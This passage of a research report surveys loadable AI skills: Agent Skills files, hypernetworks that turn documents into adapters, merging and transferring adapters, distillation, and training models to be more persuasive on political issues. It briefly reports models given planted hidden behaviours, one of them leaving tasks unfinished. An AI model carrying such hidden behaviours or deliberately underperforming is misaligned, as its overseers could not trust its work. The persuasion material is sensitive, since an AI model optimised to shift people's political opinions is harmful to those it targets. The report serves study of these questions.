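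The test doesn't always work. Kane and colleagues also gave each of five models a hidden behaviour, and small adapters brought it out strongly in four of them. The fifth model's hidden behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished, and the model had trouble learning this from examples even though it already had the behaviour.

The test also measures a model's habits more than its abilities. Google's Gemma 3 needed more training to answer English questions in Greek than to express distress, although it could presumably already write Greek.

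Tests with written instructions also suggest that the adapter for the household game brought out abilities the models already had. Swadha and colleagues had an agent compare a model's play with and without the adapter and describe the difference in a skill document. The documents recovered 58 to 71% of the adapter's gain, and one raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 5% to 55%. A few kilobytes of text could do this only because the models already knew how to read instructions, find objects and use a microwave. Qwen3-8B won nearly half of the games with no skill loaded.

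The adapter may not have been essential even for writing the instructions. An agent that tested and revised its own drafts did as well without the adapter when the adapter's behaviour was easy to guess. But rules that nobody could guess had to come from the adapter. Those rules were new to the model, even if it already had the ability to follow them.

### Which skills fit in a small file?

A small adapter can plausibly supply a company's rules, a price list, the contents of a few manuals or a preferred way of writing reports. It can also make a model reason at greater length or follow a reliable routine in a familiar kind of task. In these cases, either the adapter has little to store or the base model can already do most of what the task requires.

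Fluency in a language, broad professional knowledge and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems depend much more on the base model. Further training can improve them, but Biderman and colleagues' experiments with code suggest that this may take billions of tokens and an adapter too large to count as a small file.

If a model can do a task after reading a page of instructions, a small adapter will probably be enough. But an adapter can be enough even when written instructions aren't. In the fee-calculation test, the smaller model did better with an adapter than with any of the written skills. A developer therefore can't rule out that a loadable skill would work just because the model fails when given written instructions. A model trained without dangerous knowledge could still get some of it from an adapter, although whoever made the adapter would have to put that knowledge in its training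 data.

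## How can written instructions be turned into loadable weights?

People already share huge numbers of skill files, and a hypernetwork can turn one into an adapter in a single pass. The adapter is worth having only if it works better than simply leaving the file in the prompt. In published tests, adapters did clearly better on household games, but only slightly better or no better on more realistic agent tasks.

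### The Agent Skills format

Agent Skills is Anthropic's format for written skills. Its *Specification* requires only one file in a skill folder, SKILL.md. The file opens with a header containing a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, followed by instructions in any format. Optional subfolders hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents for it to read, and assets such as templates or lookup tables. An experimental header field can also list tools that the agent may use without further approval.

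An agent starts with only the name and description of each skill, so installing many skills adds fairly little to its prompt. Each name and description takes up about 100 tokens, while the recommended limit for a full SKILL.md is 5,000. An agent with 200 skills installed starts with about 20,000 tokens of names and descriptions, while the full instructions could take up a million.

The agent decides whether to open the file based only on its description. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. A good one lists the jobs the skill covers, such as filling in forms and merging files, and explains when to use it.

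Anthropic launched skills in October 2025, published the format as an open standard that December, and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, on 22 October 2026. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the standard. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports 1 million published skills, nearly 280 million installations, and support from more than 70 agent products, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

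Those totals seem to come from a single registry. In *Agent Skills*, a post on the foundation's website, Jones attributes them to skills.sh, so the total number of skills is probably higher. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million by adding up several sources, though a skill listed in two places counted twice. Most were small, with a median SKILL.md of about 1,200 tokens, and 60% of the skills that the researchers could download consisted of that file alone.

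### Do the documents help?

SkillsBench is a set of 87 tasks in areas such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Most would take a human specialist at least an hour, and about a third would take more than four hours. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness (the software that runs the model as an agent), with and without skills that contributors had chosen for each task. They used automatic tests to mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.

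The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and software engineering, at 9.7 and 11.6. The researchers think this is because models saw a lot of code and mathematics in training, and less about specialised procedures. On one intrusion-detection task, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%.

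These averages overstate how much a typical skill helps. The organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they picked skills from the top quarter of a quality scale. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 on that scale, compared with 6.2 for skills in general. Even so, agents did slightly worse with the skill on 13 of the 87 tasks. In some of these, the document prescribed an elaborate procedure when the agent's usual approach would have been fine.

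Compact and standard-length skills added 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7. In the ten tasks that gained most, the researchers found that the useful content was often very specific: scripts with well-chosen default settings, quirks of a data source, or the exact file format that the task required.

Models are poor at writing this kind of document on the first try. In three of the combinations, an agent wrote a skill for each task without solving it, and a fresh agent then attempted the task with that skill. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill, whereas the curated skills had raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Bad content was part of the problem, but sometimes the second agent never found the file, and sometimes the writing stage interfered with the work that followed.

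Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, found that first drafts had smaller effects on the same 87 tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 39 tasks without a skill and 35 with one it had written, while Claude Opus 4.8 went from 32 to 34. The researchers then let each model revise its skill up to five times after failed attempts. Another model read the record of each attempt and marked every instruction as followed, not followed, or not relevant to the attempt. If the agent had followed an instruction and still failed, the instruction might be wrong, whereas one it had ignored might only need clearer wording.

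With these revisions, GPT-5.5 solved 59 tasks (68%) and Opus 4.8 solved 54. GPT-5.5 scored about the same, 66.5%, with SkillsBench's curated skills in the same harness. But the comparison favours the revised skills, because each one only had to work on the task the model had revised it for. The agent also had up to six attempts and stopped at the first success, so some successes may have been luck. Testing and revision clearly improve model-written skills, but it is less clear whether the revised skills are as reusable as the curated ones.

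In everyday use, an agent has to choose among the skills its owner has installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark proposal, points out that nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which someone has picked the right skill in advance. Research on turning documents into adapters has the same limitation.

### From a document to an adapter

A hypernetwork learns to write adapters by producing them, seeing how a model performs with them attached, and adjusting. One training step goes like this:

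1. The hypernetwork reads a skill document and outputs the two thin matrices, A and B, for every weight matrix that the adapter will modify.
2. The training program attaches this adapter to the base model, whose own weights stay frozen.
3. The base model receives a task without the document and predicts, token by token, what a skilled teacher did.
4. The program measures how wrong the predictions were.
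5. It works out how the hypernetwork's weights contributed to the error and changes them slightly. It then discards the adapter and moves on to the next example.

In symbols, let s be the document, φ the hypernetwork's weights, and Δ the adapter it produces. The error, or loss, is

L = −Σ log p(teacher's next token, given the task so far and Δ)

If the model gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. At 50%, it adds only 0.7. To reduce the loss, the program needs to know how it depends on φ:

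∂L/∂φ = (∂L/∂Δ) × (∂Δ/∂φ)

The first factor is how much a small change in each adapter number would change the loss. To compute it, the program has to pass the error signal back through the whole base model, even though none of the base model's weights are updated. The second factor is how much a small change in each of the hypernetwork's weights would change those adapter numbers. Ordinary adapter training needs only the first factor, because it adjusts A and B directly.

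The base model never receives the document, so the adapter has to carry any information from it. After training, a new document needs only step 1, a single forward pass.

Earlier hypernetworks differed mainly in the input they could take. Text-to-LoRA (2025) feeds a numerical summary of a short task description to a fairly simple network. Doc-to-LoRA (2026), from some of the same researchers, takes a whole document, so the model can later answer questions about it without having it in the prompt. SHINE (2026), from another team, uses the language model itself to process the text. It collects information from every layer of the model, and the parts of the hypernetwork that write different layers of the adapter can share information with each other. Yu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both adopted SHINE's design and trained it specifically on skills.

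### LatentSkill: better than the prompt, with fewer tokens

Yu and colleagues trained their system in two stages. In the first, the base model, Qwen3-8B, had to reproduce each of the 171,000 skill documents from the adapter alone. Half the time, the hypernetwork received only the beginning of the document, and the model had to produce the rest. The second stage used 737 records from OpenAI's o3 model, covering 237 household games and 500 searches for answers to factual questions.

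The researchers tested the result on 140 household games in rooms like those in the game's training set and 134 in new rooms. Except for the first two in the table, the main alternatives learned from the same o3 records.

| Set-up | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---:|---:|
| No skill | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Document in the prompt | 52.9% | 56.0% |
| Separately trained adapter for each skill | 45.7% | 50.0% |
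| One trained adapter for all skills, plus the document | 45.0% | 47.8% |
| Text-to-LoRA | 50.7% | 47.8% |
| SHINE | 59.3% | 61.2% |
| **LatentSkill** | **74.3%** | **69.4%** |

The model scored 21.4 points higher with the generated adapters than with the document in familiar rooms, and 13.4 points higher in new ones. The adapters shortened the prompt at each step by about 64%, and in familiar rooms the model averaged 28.4 moves per game instead of 30.8. The adapters worked especially well for games with two objects. In familiar rooms, the model won 75% of these with the adapters and 33% with the document. It did worse with the adapters than with the document on cleaning tasks in both sets of rooms.

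The improvement was much smaller on the factual questions. The model gave exactly the right answer 35.6% of the time with a generated adapter, 32.6% with the document in the prompt, and 34.4% with retrieved passages and no skill. The adapter still reduced the tokens per step by 72%.

Yu and colleagues tried nine settings of the multiplier that controls the adapter's strength, from zero to 1.2, and found large differences. In familiar rooms, success peaked at 74.3% with a setting of 0.6 and fell to 22.9% at 1.2, far below the result with no adapter. The headline figure for those rooms equals the best of the nine results on the same games, so it may be slightly optimistic.

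The separately trained adapters are a weak comparison because each had few games to train on. The hypernetwork trained first on documents and then on all the records together, so it could apply what it learned from one skill to another. This helps when examples are scarce, but Zhao and colleagues' ordinary adapter for the same base model, when trained on many examples, outperformed the hypernetwork.

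The second stage covered only eight skills, five of them for household games, and the household tests used those same five. The results therefore show that the adapters work in new games, but they don't show that the hypernetwork can handle any new document. WebShop, a simulated online shop, is a closer test of that because the training records included no shopping. The generated adapters raised the model's score there from 10.3 to 23.9 out of 100, while putting the document in the prompt lowered it to 6.7.

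### Parametric Skills: a high score and a harder test

Zhao and colleagues used far more training data. Their hypernetwork first learned to encode about 101,000 documents, with extra emphasis on code, procedures and instructions, since these details are easy to lose in a long text. It then trained on about 115,000 examples of models applying skills, and finally on about 12,700 records of an agent working in OpenCode, an open-source coding tool.

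The researchers tested adapters for three base models on all 274 household games and on SkillEval, a set of 100 agent tasks that each call for one, two or three skills. SkillEval scores are averages over four runs.

| Test and base model | No skill | Document in the prompt | Ordinary trained adapter | Generated adapter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Household games: Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 75.9 | 91.2 | 93.4 |
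| Household games: Qwen3.5-4B | 26.6 | 24.5 | 82.1 | 90.1 |
| Household games: Qwen3.5-9B | 57.3 | 63.5 | 94.5 | 95.3 |
| SkillEval: Qwen3-8B | 43.6 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 48.9 |
| SkillEval: Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| SkillEval: Qwen3.5-9B | 60.2 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 63.1 |

On the household games, models with the generated adapters scored 17.5 to 65.7 points higher than models that only read the document. Much of that gap probably comes from practice, which the document-only models didn't get. The second training stage included games of this type (in one example, the model must find a tomato, heat it and put it on a countertop). The ordinary adapter, which was also trained on such games, came within about two points of the generated one on two of the three models.

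On SkillEval, the generated adapters scored higher than putting the skill document in the prompt, by 6.41 points on Qwen3-8B, 2.16 on Qwen3.5-9B and 0.04 on Qwen3.5-4B. An ordinary adapter did better on two of the models, although in this test its agent could also read the skill documents. Adding the documents to the prompt changed the scores by about a point at most, and lowered two of the three. An adapter made from a document that doesn't help can't be expected to add much, so the results may reflect how well these models use skills as much as how well hypernetworks work.

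Zhao and colleagues also built a loop that revises skills as the model works. The model attempts a task with a generated adapter, and a checker accepts or rejects the answer. If the checker rejects the answer, the system uses its feedback to rewrite the document and generates a new adapter from it. Each version of the document is in ordinary language, so a person could read it.

When the checker accepts an answer, the system scales the successful adapter to a standard size and blends it into a shared one:

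new shared adapter = 0.9 × old shared adapter + 0.1 × latest successful adapter

For later tasks, the model uses the adapter for the task plus 5% of the shared adapter. The shared adapter is weighted towards recent skills, so a skill's share of it shrinks from 10% to about 1.2% after 20 more successes.

On the single-skill SkillEval tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 46.9 without the loop, 53.2 with revision alone, and 56.5 with revision and the shared adapter. The gain from revision is unsurprising, since the model could try again after feedback. The additional gain from the adapter is about as large as the variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a small-scale test and have not yet shown whether the shared adapter would keep old skills or mix them up over hundreds of tasks.

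### Does the adapter contain the document?

A generated adapter could improve a model's play without storing much of the text it came from. In *SKILL2STEER*, Li and Chen (2026) tested this by giving their hypernetwork the wrong document. Their system adds a small correction to each layer's output, whereas LoRA changes the weight matrices. Each skill takes up 2.4 million numbers, about a ninth the size of one of Yu and colleagues' adapters.

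Qwen3-8B answered 46.6% of 1,500 simple factual questions correctly with corrections made from the right document, and 47.9% with corrections made from a document from a different kind of task. Averaging the corrections for nine skills worked as well as choosing the right one each time. Random corrections of the same size did not help, so the training mattered even though the choice of document didn't. Li and Chen report that with LoRA adapters, too, the wrong skill and an average of several skills both did as well as the right one.

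The model's behaviour suggests why. Without the corrections, it wrote more than 2,000 characters per step and often answered without searching. With them, it wrote about 45 characters per step and searched first on 99.9% of questions. Writing briefly and searching first is one general habit, and any skill document was enough to trigger it. The training had mostly elicited something the model could already do, rather than teaching it something new.

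Li and Chen tested only one base model and one kind of task, in which the same habit helps with every skill. They note that the document may matter more when skills differ in their factual content. But the household games show hints of the same effect. In a small test by Yu and colleagues on 31 games that involve examining an object under a lamp, the model won 21 with the adapter for that skill, 19 with the adapter for moving objects, and 16 without an adapter.

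Adapters also seem to lose much of the detail in skill documents. Zhao and colleagues had models reproduce skill documents from generated adapters, and an AI judge scored the copies. The best training settings averaged 39.7 out of 100. Under the judge's instructions, a score in that range means that a copy captures only superficial or secondary details. Later training on tasks may strengthen the parts that matter for those tasks, but a rough copy would probably miss the exact formats and settings that made documents useful in SkillsBench. An adapter also cannot replace a script that the agent needs to run, so a skill with scripts would have to keep its folder.

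The most informative experiment would give a hypernetwork documents containing arbitrary rules that the model couldn't guess, then check whether each generated adapter makes the model follow the rules in its own document and not those in another. Nobody has yet reported this experiment, and until someone does, a good score with a generated adapter is weak evidence that the model has learned what the document says.

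### Limits

All these experiments used base models with four to nine billion weights. Small models have the most trouble following long instructions, so they have the most to gain from an adapter. A larger model may follow the document well without an adapter, in which case the main benefit would be a shorter prompt. Most of the evidence also comes from household games and factual questions, with one test each on shopping and general agent work.

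In the main tests, the model was also given the right skill from the start. Yu and colleagues assumed correct selection, and Zhao and colleagues used a fixed list that matched each type of household game to its adapter. With Agent Skills, the agent reads the descriptions and chooses for itself. An adapter system would need a similar way to choose, and wrong choices would lower its scores. If Li and Chen's result holds more widely, picking the wrong adapter may do little harm, but there would also be little reason to have a separate adapter for each skill.

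Training the hypernetwork takes far more tokens than the adapter saves in each game. Yu and colleagues' first training stage processed about three billion tokens, made up of ten passes through about 300 million. In familiar rooms, the adapter reduced the total prompt from about 37,000 tokens per game to about 12,500. Even if a token took no more compute in training than in a prompt, the model would have to play about 120,000 games to save as much compute as that stage used. A busy service could reach that number, but one that already stores its processed prompts would save less per game and need more games.

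Each base model also needs its own hypernetwork, so Zhao and colleagues trained three for their three Qwen models. A company that replaces its base model has to train a new hypernetwork and regenerate every adapter, but it can keep its SKILL.md files unchanged.

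## Can skills be combined, or moved to a different model?

Two adapters for the same base model can be combined by adding their weight changes, but the skills often interfere with each other unless the combination is trained. Moving an adapter to a different base model is harder. In tests on image models, one of the best methods for converting a weight change kept only a third to a half of its benefit. Training a new adapter usually works better, and for many tasks so does giving the new model written instructions.

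### Adding adapters together

An adapter changes a weight matrix from W to W + ΔW, so the obvious way to load two skills is to add both changes:

W′ = W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂

Researchers call this merging. It requires no further training, and the merged model runs at normal speed. The drawback is that each change was trained on the base model without the other present.

The problem appears even in a model with only two weights. Suppose the weights are (1, 1), and the model multiplies each of two inputs by the corresponding weight and adds the results. Task A has inputs (2, 1) and a correct output of 8. Task B has inputs (1, 2) and a correct output of −2. The base model outputs 3 for both. Training on task A adds (2, 1) to the weights, and training on task B adds (−1, −2).

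| Model | Weights | Output on task A (target 8) | Output on task B (target −2) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Base | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Base + update A | (3, 2) | 8 | 7 |
| Base + update B | (0, −1) | −1 | −2 |
| Base + both updates | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |

Each update gets its own task right when used alone, but adding both moves each output only a fifth of the way to its target. They conflict because both tasks use both inputs, and task A needs larger weights while task B needs smaller ones. If task A used only the first input and task B only the second, the updates would not interfere. Updates that change the weights in similar ways can also overshoot. If the target for task B were 8 as well, its update would be (1, 2), and the merged model would output 12 on both tasks instead of 8.

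Real adapters can overlap a lot. Swadha and colleagues compared adapters for 20 skills, all made by Yu and colleagues' hypernetwork, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.88 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Adding two of these at full strength is therefore close to doubling the strength of one, and in the household games, a model could play very badly when an adapter was too strong. In a small test in *LatentSkill*, a model won 21 of 31 games with the better of two adapters alone, 20 with both added directly, and 25 when the researchers included the shared parts once instead of twice.

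Ilharco and colleagues popularized this kind of addition in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They subtracted a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy to get a "task vector", which they could add to a model to give it a skill or subtract to weaken one. A year later, Yadav and colleagues introduced *TIES-Merging* to reduce the conflicts. TIES discards the smallest changes. For each weight, it then determines whether the remaining changes mostly increase or decrease the weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example above, it would keep +2 from task A for the first weight and −2 from task B for the second. The outputs would be 5 and 1, so each would move two-fifths of the way to its target instead of one-fifth.

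### READ: training the links between skills

A method from September 2026 called READ trains the way skills interact. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, start from the two thin matrices in each adapter, A for picking out input patterns and B for shifting the output. READ stacks the matrices of all the skills and puts a small matrix, G, between them:

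ΔW = B(all skills) × G × A(all skills)

G sets which patterns trigger which shifts. If G is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), each skill's patterns trigger only its own shifts, and the result is the same as plain addition. Nonzero entries off the diagonal can let one skill's patterns trigger another's shifts.

To add a new skill, READ freezes the base model, all the adapters (including the new one) and every entry of G that it trained for earlier skills. It trains only the entries that lead to the new skill's shifts. Patterns from old skills can therefore trigger the new skill's shifts, but the entries that would let the new skill's patterns trigger old shifts stay at zero. Adding a sixth skill to Llama-3.2-3B requires training only 21,504 numbers. A program then folds the result into the base model's weights.

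This leaves the old skills' own corrections intact, but their scores may still drop because the model adds the new skill's shifts to the same outputs. READ deals with this by training each addition on examples from the new task and all earlier ones.

Li and colleagues added three to six skills, one at a time, to two small models. They compared this method with fourteen other ways of combining the same adapters into one model. The table shows five of the methods, with scores for Llama-3.2-3B on four sets of tasks and an average that also includes Qwen3-4B. A perfect score is 1, and scores on some GLUE tasks can be negative.

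| Method | GLUE (6 language tasks) | SuperGLUE (4 harder ones) | Domain (3 specialised tasks) | BBH (6 reasoning tasks) | Average, both models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| READ | 0.823 | 0.783 | 0.887 | 0.445 | 0.774 |
| RegMean | 0.631 | 0.605 | 0.844 | 0.439 | 0.684 |
| Plain averaging | 0.016 | 0.547 | 0.695 | 0.392 | 0.497 |
| Task arithmetic | −0.083 | 0.550 | 0.682 | 0.421 | 0.458 |
| TIES | 0.047 | 0.455 | 0.617 | 0.425 | 0.414 |

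READ beat the best of the fourteen alternatives in 24 of 32 test sequences, and all eight losses were on the reasoning tasks. READ kept the old skills on those tasks but often failed to learn enough of the new one. The strongest alternative was usually RegMean, a 2022 method that solves for merged weights that keep the merged model's outputs close to those of the separate models. Several newer methods did much worse, and TIES did worse on average than the simple addition it was meant to improve.

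READ has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on examples from every task, while most of the alternatives only combine finished files. This extra training may explain most of its lead. When Li and colleagues varied which links READ could train and how it represented the adapters, all six versions scored within 1.7 points of each other. So the rule in the paper's title, that new skills should never write to old ones, seems to matter little for the average score.

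The need for examples also limits who can use READ, because someone who downloads two adapters from strangers usually has no training data for either. The tests covered only tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as labelling a review as positive or negative, so it isn't clear how well READ would combine skills for writing or for long agent tasks.

### Choosing one adapter for each request

Routing avoids interference between adapters by never using them together. A program called a router attaches the adapter that seems most suitable for each request, so a new skill can't damage the old ones. However, this adds a step to every request, and the router may pick the wrong adapter.

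Routing also doesn't help much when one request needs two skills, such as summarising a medical paper in a company's house style. Some systems choose a new mixture of adapters for every token, but then the router has to run throughout the answer. Li and colleagues compared READ with a router that always made the right choice, and READ scored 6.4 points higher on average. Either some tasks benefited from more than one skill, or the extra training helped again.

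Written skills are easier to combine, since an agent can read two documents for the same task. Combining a document with an adapter is less predictable. In Swadha and colleagues' tests, the household adapter alone won 81% of games. Adding a 148-word document raised this to 86%, but an 847-word document lowered it to 72%, probably because the adapter's training prompts never included this kind of text. Testing each file separately would not have revealed either effect.

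### Why an adapter fits only its own base model

The simplest obstacle to moving an adapter to a different model is that its matrices may be the wrong shape. An adapter for Qwen3-8B has matrices for 36 layers, and most of these matrices take lists of 4,096 numbers. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and uses lists of 3,584 numbers, so the multiplications can't be carried out.

An adapter can have the right shape for another model and still not work there, because two models can represent the same thing with different numbers. The 700th number in a list might respond to negation in one model and to French words in another. *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an adapter's corrections depend on these numbers. In another model, the adapter therefore applies the wrong corrections.

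In *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills could be moved between two image classifiers with identical shapes but different training data. They fine-tuned one on eight tasks and added the weight changes directly to the other. The second model's average accuracy rose by 0.28 percentage points, less than 1% of the 32 points that fine-tuning it would have added.

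The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is a further obstacle to moving an adapter between language models. Different model families split the same sentence in different places, so an adapter moved to another family would receive token sequences unlike those it was trained on.

An adapter works better on a new model if that model is an updated version of the old one. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, then continued training the base model on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news in turn. After each stage, the old adapter worked less well than it had on the original model, but still better than no adapter. A small update to a model may therefore weaken existing adapters without disabling them.

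### Converting the file

Rinaldi and colleagues' own method, THESEUS, translates a weight change from one model's internal representations to the other's. It runs the same inputs through both models, records the lists of numbers inside each, and finds the rotation that best lines them up. It then applies the rotation to the weight change:

ΔW(new model) = T(out) × ΔW(old model) × T(in)ᵀ

T(in) and T(out) are the rotations for a layer's inputs and outputs, and ᵀ reverses a rotation. The process trains no weights. The gain was now 15.2 of a possible 32 points for the two classifiers with identical shapes, 10.7 of 31.6 with a wider target model, and 6.6 of 21 with a target model that was both wider and deeper.

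The researchers also moved changes from T5-3B, a Google language model, to the smaller T5-Large. They then trained only a small classifier on top of T5-Large. With 20 batches of training examples, the average score was 79.9% with the converted change and 57.9% without it. With 100 batches, the scores were 85.8% and 81.9%. So conversion helped most when there was little data to train the new model.

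*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for moving adapters that needs no example inputs. It compares only the weights of the two models and takes about 20 minutes on a modest graphics card. The paper reported an average relative gain of 0.85% for adapters moved between small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, against 0.98% for adapters trained directly on the new model. Direct training produced hardly any gain to transfer, so the closeness of these averages shows little about how complete the transfer was. The sixteen individual results also give different averages from those reported, 0.67% for transferred adapters and 1.32% for directly trained ones, and two of the sixteen account for most of the transferred gain. The largest gain from direct training was 7.7%, for Llama-3.2-3B on a common-sense test, where the transferred adapter raised the score by only 0.2%.

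Another option is to convert an adapter and then keep training it. Dinh and colleagues used this method to move adapters from Qwen2.5-7B to a related model that also handles images. On ten text tasks, the converted adapters averaged 83.3%, compared with 82.2% for adapters trained from scratch for the same number of steps. The converted adapters also differed in size from the new ones, which could account for some of the gain. Someone who already has the training examples gets little from the old adapter, except perhaps a faster start. Xu and colleagues' method for updated base models reached the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the alternatives.

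### Passing on a skill by distillation

In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's answers to a set of prompts. Only text passes between them, so the two models can have different shapes, representations and tokenizers. Yu and colleagues used distillation when they trained their hypernetwork on records of o3 playing household games.

The difficulty is finding prompts that bring out the skill, especially if the original training data is private. *TuneShift-KD* (Guan, Ohene-Agyei and colleagues, 2026) starts with five examples and uses a language model to write 20 more like them. It sends each new prompt to the teacher and to the teacher's base model. If the teacher can predict its own answer very well but the base model's answer less well, the prompt probably draws on something the teacher learned in fine-tuning, so the system keeps it. The language model then uses the kept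 prompts as examples to write more, and the student trains on the teacher's answers. The method improved students from other model families on maths, programming and reasoning, and it beat an earlier method, Trans-LoRA, which needs a filter trained on the original data. In *TiTok* (2025), the teacher writes the questions as well as the answers.

Some of the skill can be lost even when the teacher and student are the same model. Swadha and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer about 240 requests for each of 41 skills with the skill document in its prompt, then trained an adapter to give the same answers without the document. On 323 test tasks, the model scored 55.5% with no skill, 77.0% with the document and 68.0% with a rank-16 adapter. The rank-16 adapter therefore kept 58% of the gain from the document, and a rank-64 adapter kept 47%.

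### Four ways for an ability to spread

| Method | What the recipient needs | Cost | How much of the ability survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the adapter to a model with the same base | Identical base weights and software that can attach adapters | Copying a file, often tens of megabytes | All of it |
| Give a document to any model | Enough ability to follow the text, and any tools it calls for | Almost nothing to copy, but extra tokens whenever the model reads it | From almost none to most |
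| Retrain the adapter for another base | The training examples, and a way to train the new model | One training run, often a few GPU-hours | Usually most or all, if the new base is capable enough |
| Distil the skill into another model | The teacher's answers to suitable prompts, and a way to train the student | Generating the answers, then a training run | About half in the same-model test; it varies with the prompts and the student |

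Copying is the only method that reliably preserves everything, because the recipient ends up with exactly the same weights as the original.

Documents can be used with the most models, but the results are uneven. The document that raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate in the household game from 5% to 55% also raised Qwen3.5-4B's from 2% to 66%. Both models had mostly failed by typing invalid commands, so part of the gain came from fixing that simple problem. Other instructions are harder to pass on in writing. Swadha and colleagues trained one adapter to make the model check its inventory just before the winning move, and the model did so in 87% of games. The same base model did so in only 3% of games when given the instruction in a document.

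Retraining preserves more of the skill, provided that someone has kept the training examples. With Zhao and colleagues' ordinary household adapters, three different Qwen models won between 82% and 95% of games. Xu and colleagues estimate that retraining one adapter of moderate size takes about four hours on an A100 chip. That is manageable for a person with one adapter, but a burden for a company with 2,000 to replace, which would need about 8,000 GPU-hours.

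Distillation is the main option for someone who can query a model but has neither its weights nor its training data. The teacher's owner doesn't have to share a file or know about it, although they can watch for unusual patterns of requests. The student may also learn things from the teacher besides the intended skill.

### How modular are skills?

Sotala expected digital minds to share "self-contained skill modules" if skills could be modularised. Adapters are separate files, but they are not self-contained, because the base model supplies most of the ability. Exact copies of that model can still share adapters much as Sotala described.

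Even exact copies of a model can't simply keep adding modules, however. In Li and colleagues' tests, merging a handful of adapters by addition often ruined skills that had worked separately. Switching between adapters is easy, but using several at once may not work without more training.

The most portable form of a trained skill may be the set of examples used to train it. Anyone with the examples can train an adapter for a new base model, and it will probably work better than a converted adapter. Unlike in Sotala's picture, each new kind of model has to learn the skill again, though this may take only hours.

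In Bostrom's extreme version, a few shared modules supply nearly all of a mind's abilities. This version has even less support, because adapters and documents both rely on what the base model has already learned. But an ability can spread widely without being that modular, because one file works on every copy of a popular open-weight model.

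## How much persuasive ability can added training supply?

Added training can make a weak model somewhat more persuasive. The clearest gain so far came from using a second model, which isn't an adapter, to pick the first model's replies. In the same experiment, fine-tuning on successful conversations made no detectable difference. A smaller study of actual adapters did find a gain, but only compared with an unusual baseline. With only written instructions, leading models already persuade people better than expert humans do.

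### From likes to opinions

The idea that training could make small models unusually persuasive dates from at least 2024. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.57 million pairs of tweets from company accounts. In a typical pair, the same account posted two similar messages within 45 days, and one got far more likes. Small models trained on this data beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PersuasionBench, the researchers' own set of tests. But likes are weak evidence of persuasion, since people can like a tweet without changing their minds.

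*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured opinions directly. It reported 76,977 participants, all UK adults, and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is how many points higher the average final rating was among people the model tried to persuade than among people who had no such conversation.

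### Fine-tuning compared with choosing replies

The researchers tested two kinds of persuasion training, separately and together, on Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. One was ordinary fine-tuning, in which they trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round.

The other method added a selector and left the Llama models' weights unchanged. The selector was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, the selector scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

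Hackenburg and colleagues' supplement gives the effect of each combination in points, calculated as if everyone who dropped out had kept their original opinion.

| Model | No persuasion training | Fine-tuning | Selector | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.72 | 6.47 | 8.57 | 8.76 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.42 | 7.56 | 9.45 | 9.60 |

Across both models, fine-tuning added 0.26 points, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.69. This is consistent with no effect, and a gain of even one point is unlikely. The selector added 2.32 points. It raised the smaller model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

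Nearly all of the small model's improvement came from the selector, for which the researchers had fine-tuned a different and much larger model. Fine-tuning the small model itself did very little, though accounts of this result sometimes credit it with the improvement. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), for example, quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems".

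An adapter changes which replies a model tends to write, and it works only with its own base model. A selector can work with any model that can produce several candidate replies, but it needs far more computation because it discards 11 or more replies for each one it keeps. The small Llama model in this experiment could run on a laptop, but the complete system that matched GPT-4o could not, because its selector was also a version of GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's servers. Someone could presumably build a selector from an open-weight model, or train an adapter to write the replies that a selector prefers, but the experiment tested neither.

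The selector helped much less with models that companies had already trained extensively for conversation, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, adding 0.63 points to an average effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the selector less to choose from.

### Instructions, facts and accuracy

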